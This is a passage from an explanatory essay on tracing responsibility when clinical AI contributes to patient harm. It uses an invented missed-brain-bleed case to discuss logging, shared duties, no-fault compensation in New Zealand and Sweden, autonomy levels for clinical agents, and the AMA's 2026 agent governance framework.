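Suppose the hospital had recorded the radiologist's first reading, kept logs, drawn a responsibility map and maintained a safety case. The investigator would have much more to work with:

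| Step | What the investigator could find | Who must answer | What would remain in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the training scans | The number of thin bleeds used in training and testing | The vendor's clinical safety officer, for accepting the risk | Whether the number was too low |
| Releasing the update | Any comparison of the two versions, and the score each gives the man's scan | The person who approved the release | Whether better performance elsewhere justified the loss |
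| Setting the alert threshold | The options considered and the expected number of missed bleeds | The committee's chair | Whether three missed bleeds in 1,000 scans are too many |
| Setting the reading quota | The time radiologists spent on each scan, and any complaints about it | The manager | Whether more time would have helped |
| Leaving the scan unflagged | A score of 52 against a threshold of 60 | The person named as the software's owner at the hospital | Why the network gave that score |
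| Reading the scan | Her finding before and after she saw the result | The radiologist | Whether she could have noticed the blood |

Answerability changes the most. Every step now has someone who can explain it, including the one where no person made a decision. The family is also more likely to learn about the quota and the update, because the investigator no longer has to start from the radiologist's report and guess what else to look for.

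These records settle fewer questions about blame. Investigators could not tell from a log whether the radiologist had the capacity to notice a faint line at that moment, so the dispute between Neil Levy and his critics would continue. They also could not use the records to decide how many missed bleeds a hospital should accept. They still could not explain why the network gave the scan 52, but they could rerun the scan and find that the update had lowered its score, which may be all the vendor needs to know to correct the problem. If every party had acted reasonably, better records would make it clearer that no one was to blame.

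The table also applies only if the vendor cooperates. An English hospital can ask for the manufacturer's safety case, but a hospital elsewhere may have to negotiate access to test results before it buys the software, because it will have much less bargaining power after an injury.

### Accepting duties beforehand

If an investigation finds that no one was at fault, somebody still has to deal with the consequences. Lang and colleagues want clinicians, hospitals, programmers and their companies each to take on some responsibility for harms for which they are not strictly blameworthy. They call this shared responsibilisation, and it differs from proposals that make one person responsible for everything.

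Lang and colleagues borrow the idea of "forced supererogation" from the philosopher Shlomo Cohen. A supererogatory act, such as giving a stranger a kidney, goes beyond duty. On Cohen's account, sometimes the only alternative to such an act is to do something wrong, though blamelessly. In the version of the bleed case where everyone took care, the hospital and the vendor might owe the family nothing under the usual rules. But leaving a paralysed man without help or an explanation still seems wrong, so Lang and colleagues would want the hospital and the vendor to do more than those rules demand.

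A hospital could turn this into a set of duties in advance. In the brain-bleed case, the radiologist might agree to meet with the family, the hospital to investigate and pay for immediate care, and the vendor to hand over its test results and retest the software within a month. Once they signed this agreement, breaking it would be an ordinary fault that an investigator could trace. Specific duties would also be easier to enforce than a general promise to share responsibility.

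Getting everyone to sign is difficult. A vendor that is already hard to sue has little financial reason to sign, while a radiologist who wants to keep her job may feel she has no choice. The agreement could then place the firmest duties on the people with the least power to refuse them. Hospitals could counter this by refusing to buy from vendors that would not sign. Lang and colleagues make a philosophical argument for sharing responsibility but offer no evidence about how companies would respond.

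### Learning and payment without blame

Two older institutions deliberately separate the aims a malpractice suit combines. Incident reporting is meant to help hospitals learn from harm, and no-fault compensation pays injured patients without requiring them to prove negligence.

Reporting systems often promise confidentiality because frightened staff hide mistakes. In the United States, a 2005 federal law protects the analyses that hospitals send to patient safety organisations from use in most lawsuits. In England, the national body that investigates patient safety incidents can keep witnesses' accounts confidential. These protections probably make staff more candid, but an investigator may learn who made each decision and why while nobody has to explain it to the injured patient or the family. A reasonable compromise is to protect opinions and admissions but give the family the facts, such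 as the software's version and score.

New Zealand has run a no-fault compensation scheme for injuries since 1974. It covers injuries caused by medical treatment, and in return patients generally cannot sue for compensation. A separate official, the Health and Disability Commissioner, investigates complaints about care. A patient can receive money without accusing anyone and still seek an explanation. This arrangement suits injuries involving AI well, because a patient does not have to work out whether the surgeon, the hospital or the software was at fault before being compensated.

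Sweden's no-fault scheme does not pay every injured patient, because it mainly covers injuries that an experienced specialist would have avoided. It would probably pay the man if such a specialist would have seen the blood. If the bleed was too faint for almost any specialist to notice, he might receive nothing, although he would be just as badly hurt.

A no-fault scheme also removes some of the pressure to investigate. Discovery in a lawsuit is slow and expensive, but it can force a vendor to produce documents it would rather withhold. If a public fund pays every claim and charges vendors nothing, a vendor has little financial reason to find out why its software missed the bleed. A country that adopted such a scheme for medical AI would need another way to obtain the vendor's records, and might charge companies more when their products injured more people. New Zealand and Sweden have paid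 patients this way for decades, which is good evidence that such schemes are workable, but not that they help anyone trace an AI system's errors.

### What better records cost

The most obvious drawback of the new procedure is the extra time it takes. If entering a first finding takes 20 seconds a scan and each disagreement takes another minute, the procedure adds about six hours to the 83 hours that radiologists spend on 1,000 scans at five minutes each. This 7% increase seems manageable, but only if the manager allows more time per scan in the quota. Otherwise, the radiologists will have to spend less time reading each scan, which will reduce the control that the procedure is meant to document.

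Prompts can also wear people out. On the assumptions used above, a radiologist would be right in about 98% of the cases that triggered a prompt, since nearly all the disagreements would be over false flags or bleeds she had already found. She might soon start dismissing prompts without looking again. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026), a synthesis of research from several fields, reports that repeated warnings make clinicians less responsive to important ones, and that detailed explanations can overload them and push them towards accepting the AI's advice. Adding another alert after each accident may therefore make further accidents more likely.

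Records also expose clinicians to lawsuits. If a radiologist reports blood on a scan and then withdraws the finding, a plaintiff's lawyer can show the jury both entries. A log might also show that she spent 40 seconds on the scan. Radiologists who know they are being timed may leave scans open while they do something else, which would make the recorded times misleading.

But complete logs can also protect clinicians. A log that includes one wrongly dismissed flag also includes the false flags that radiologists rightly dismissed, 29 in every 1,000 scans, and a similar error rate made mock jurors more lenient. The log may also show that every radiologist in the department was reading too quickly to meet the quota, which would leave the manager with more to explain than any one radiologist. Clinicians are most at risk when a hospital logs their overrides in detail but keeps no comparable record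 of managers' and vendors' decisions.

### Agents that act without case-by-case review

All the designs that depend on a clinician's judgement break down when no clinician judges the case. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* by Liu and Liu (2026) describes five levels of autonomy. They apply to a particular task in a particular workflow, so the same product can be at different levels in different parts of a hospital. The examples here are from the invented hospital:

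| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Informational support (A0) | Software displays the guideline on head injuries |
| Advisory decision support (A1) | Software flags a scan |
| Human-confirmed execution (A2) | Software prepares a discharge order, and a doctor approves it |
| Bounded delegated action (A3) | Software closes unflagged scans under set conditions |
| Adaptive autonomous management (A4) | Software plans a patient's follow-up and revises the plan over several weeks |

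The most important boundary for tracing a harm is between A2 and A3, where Liu and Liu say that software begins to act without someone approving each case. Beyond that boundary, the only decision an investigator can trace may be the committee's, perhaps from a year earlier. Lang and colleagues report the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci's argument that whoever delegates a task to AI remains responsible for the result. If clinicians use AI to run a weighted lottery for scarce treatment, they are as responsible for the outcome as if they had thrown darts at a weighted board. By this reasoning, the committee cannot excuse itself by saying that the software closed the scan.

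Liu and Liu propose two documents for such systems. An "automation scope of practice" would record what the software may do and under what conditions, much as a hospital defines what a nurse or a surgeon may do. An "autonomy safety case" would connect that authority to evidence from where the hospital uses the software. If the supporting conditions fail, the hospital would withhold, reduce or suspend the software's authority. In the invented case, an untested update could automatically return the software from closing scans to only flagging them. Someone would then have to examine the update before restoring the software's authority, and sign for that decision. Liu and Liu apply their scheme to documented systems and hypothetical scenarios, but they say independent researchers still have to test whether people classify systems consistently and how the scheme affects care.

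Regular checks of closed scans would help, but they would find too few missed bleeds to show that the update had made the software worse. The software would close about 11,300 of the hospital's 12,000 head scans a year, including 36 that show a bleed. A radiologist who reread 5% of the closed scans, about 570, could expect to find fewer than two bleeds. Before the update, when the software missed 24 bleeds a year, she could have expected to find just over one. Comparing the two versions directly would be far more informative.

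Harm is even harder to trace when agents work with each other. Ahmed and colleagues point out that one agent's output often becomes another's input, so a mistake can grow along the chain and become difficult to detect or attribute. If one hospital's agent cancels a follow-up scan because of a message from another hospital's agent, a log that records only the cancellation is of little use. The investigator also needs the message, its source and the rule that allowed the first agent to act on it.

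According to *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* (2026), most academic medical centres designed their governance for AI that advises. Their rules cover how to validate an output and present it to a clinician, but not what to do about a system that updates a medication list while a person "nominally supervises".

The AMA published a governance framework for clinical AI agents in October 2026. Its main principle, according to *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare* (Vaidya, 2026), is that agents need supporting evidence and consistently high performance before they perform clinical functions. The framework sets out four questions, which cover what tasks an agent may perform, in what situations, and who is accountable for what it does. *AMA* (Bruce, 2026) adds that these questions are meant to guide decisions on liability and licensing. The framework is a proposal from a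 professional association, so hospitals can ignore it, and nobody has yet shown that it makes harms easier to trace.

It does approach agents in a sensible order, since a hospital has to decide what an agent may do before it can say who is accountable for the agent's mistakes. The AMA's position in *Who can be licensed as a physician?* is that AI cannot hold a physician's licence. A medical board therefore could not discipline an agent for closing a scan, and if no physician had seen the scan, the board might have no one to discipline.

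Someone at the hospital would have to answer instead. The AMA's general guidance on adopting AI starts with making executives accountable, before writing policies or assessing vendors. At the invented hospital, the family could then question a named executive about the bleed the agent missed. But the executive could give them a useful answer only if the hospital had kept the agent's logs and tested the version that closed the man's scan.
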